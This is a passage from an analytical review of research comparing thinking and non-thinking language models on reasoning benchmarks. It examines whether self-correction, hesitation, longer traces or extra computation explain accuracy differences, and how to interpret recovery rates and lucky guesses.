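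Thinking models show more of these habits partly because longer traces have more room for them, but a long ordinary answer still contains fewer corrections and alternatives than a thinking trace of similar length. Nyandwi and colleagues sorted responses into five groups by word count. For text models, all three habits were more common in thinking traces in every group except the shortest, and the ranking of lifts was broadly the same within each group.

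None of this shows that the habits cause right answers. A model may sound suitably confident because its solution is going well, and a model that corrects itself must first have made a mistake. Even the comparison within problems, like Wang and Reid's blind labelling of extra text, can't show whether a habit helped or the attempt was already going well.

The researchers came closer to a causal test by changing the prompt for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. One prompt told the model to express doubt at every step. On MATH-500, this raised the share of responses that expressed uncertainty from 55.0% to 97.6% and lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 80.2%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. A second prompt, which encouraged the high-lift behaviours, raised accuracy to 90.6% on MATH-500 and 62.0% on the MMLU-Pro questions.

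Hesitation is one of the most recognisable features of a thinking model's style, so the first result counts against the idea that the style itself raises scores. The second result is harder to interpret because its prompt included an instruction to identify the right domain framework, which is advice about solving the problem as well as presenting the answer. Both prompts also changed several behaviours at once.

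On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, the 2-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3-VL corrected itself in 64.0% of responses, compared with 4.7% for the instruct version. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 61.3% and 11.3%, still a gap of 50 points, but the thinking version's lead in accuracy shrank from 18.3 points to less than 2. If visible self-correction had produced the lead, the lead should have shrunk less. Perhaps the larger instruct model made fewer mistakes that needed correcting, or corrected them without saying so.

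### Recovering from mistakes

Self-correction could still matter a lot when something has gone wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore defined a recovery rate, the share of responses that reach the right answer despite at least one detected failure. Failures include invalid logic, factual errors, misreading the question and skipping necessary steps.

| Benchmark | Recovery, thinking | Recovery, non-thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, non-thinking |
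|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% | 6.3% | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% | 36.5% | 29.7% |
| MathVista | 45.9% | 47.5% | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| MMMU (knowledge, with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% | 54.1% | 58.4% |

On the first three benchmarks, thinking models recovered 2.3 to 2.7 times as often. On MathVista and MMMU, recovery rates were about equal, and thinking models led because they made fewer mistakes. On MathVista, 31.9% of their responses contained logical failures, compared with 55.3% for the other models.

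By a rough calculation, better recovery could account for the thinking models' whole lead on MATH-500. Both groups got 96–99% of responses right when GPT-4o detected no failure. If the figure on MATH-500 was 98%, the accuracies and recovery rates imply that about 30% of responses in each group contained a failure. The difference in recovery rates would then add about 0.3 × (40.8 − 17.8), or 7 points, which equals the lead. On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives failures in about 57% of thinking responses and 51% of the others. The thinking models recovered more often there, but more of their responses contained a failure, and the two groups tied.

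The term "recovery" is misleading, though. The list of failures includes lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached by wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. On MATH-500, GPT-4o labeled 7.9% of thinking responses and 3.6% of the others as lucky guesses. By the calculation above, that is about two thirds of the recoveries in each group. MATH-500 answers are hard to guess, so some of these responses may have been valid solutions that GPT-4o mislabeled because they looked messy. Either way, most of the recoveries aren't clear cases of a model finding and fixing its own error.

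The 4,778 responses with a detected failure provide better evidence of real repairs. Those that contained a self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end with the right answer. This is only an association, and the recovery rate does not account for length. A longer trace gives a model more chances to fix a mistake, so an instruct model might recover more often if it wrote as much.

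The two groups of models also aren't perfectly matched. The non-thinking text models include one base model, which may have made the instruct group look worse. Qwen3-8B scored 85.1% on MATH-500 with thinking on and a limit of 16,384 tokens, well below the 95.7% that Althoubi measured with twice the limit, so cut-off traces or missed answers may have lowered the thinking models' scores.

### Longer without being better

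On LogiQA2, the non-thinking models scored 4.3 points higher than the thinking models, although the thinking models almost certainly wrote more. Nyandwi and colleagues think that quickly recognizing an argument's structure helps on this benchmark. They argue that skipping steps worked for the non-thinking models, which did so in 34.2% of responses, compared with 20.3% for the thinking models.

That explanation is doubtful, because responses with shortcuts were right only 23.1% of the time across the three text benchmarks. GPT-4o also labelled 11.8% of the non-thinking models' LogiQA2 responses as lucky guesses, compared with 4.4% for thinking models, a difference larger than the gap in accuracy. LogiQA2 is multiple-choice, so lucky guesses can noticeably affect scores. With only four text models of each kind, the result is stronger evidence that thinking didn't help than that it did harm.

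Results on tasks about individual letters are mixed. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples in the prompt, thinking lowered accuracy on real palindromes from 90.75% to 77.25%, while accuracy on the other strings stayed at almost 100%. The examples may have caused the drop, because thinking helped when the prompt contained none. If they paired each string with a bare answer, they may have encouraged the model to cut its reasoning short. Format doesn't explain the drop, since the grading program could read every answer. Thinking slightly improved the same model's accuracy at counting the characters in a string,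 from 98% to 100% with four examples.

Gemma4-31B scored about the same with thinking on and off on most of these tasks. The logs record zero thinking tokens for it in both modes, so it may not have written any extra reasoning, and its scores may not be another case of extra length failing to help. Larni and colleagues also warn that turning thinking on or off changes the chat template and the allowed length as well as the reasoning.

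*MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of reasoning with 2,646 multiple-choice questions about sets of everyday images. Inductive questions require a model to find a pattern, for example by picking the leaf with the same disease as several others. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step lowered their scores on these questions, and giving thinking models a larger budget for reasoning didn't help. Longer reasoning did raise scores on analogical questions, such as choosing an animal to complete a pair.

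The results for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on and off weakly support this. Thinking raised its overall score from 42.8% to 45.3%. On inductive questions, its score rose from 55.7% to 56.6%, a difference of four questions out of 429. It gained 3.7 points on analogical questions and 6.1 on causal ones. The groups are small enough that chance could explain much of the variation between them. Li and colleagues suggest that induction may suit faster thinking. Another possibility is that inductive questions depend mostly on how well the model perceives the images, which writing more text doesn't improve.

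### What these cases rule out

If length raised scores by itself, it should have raised them on these tests too. This is a good argument against the idea that graders reward length, since such graders would favour the longer response whatever the subject. But all these tests have answer keys, so the results are weak evidence about benchmarks where a judge or voter rates the whole response.

The argument also gives some reason to doubt that style explains the higher scores. Thinking models express doubt and correct themselves far more often than ordinary models on both LogiQA2 and MATH-500, but they score higher only on MATH-500. If sounding careful helped in general, they should have scored higher on both. It could still help on some tasks, since spelling out each step of a calculation may prevent mistakes that don't arise when a model compares pictures.

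The argument is much weaker against extra computation. More computation helps only if the task has intermediate results to work out and the model can do so. Long multiplication has such results, but recognising a leaf disease may not. Longer reasoning can also help on some questions and replace a correct first answer with a wrong one on others, leaving the average unchanged. A zero effect on one benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a large effect of computation on another.

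To separate the effect of reasoning from that of extra computation, researchers have to change the content of the trace on tasks where thinking helps. Carlon and colleagues did this by swapping in reasoning about a different question, and accuracy fell.
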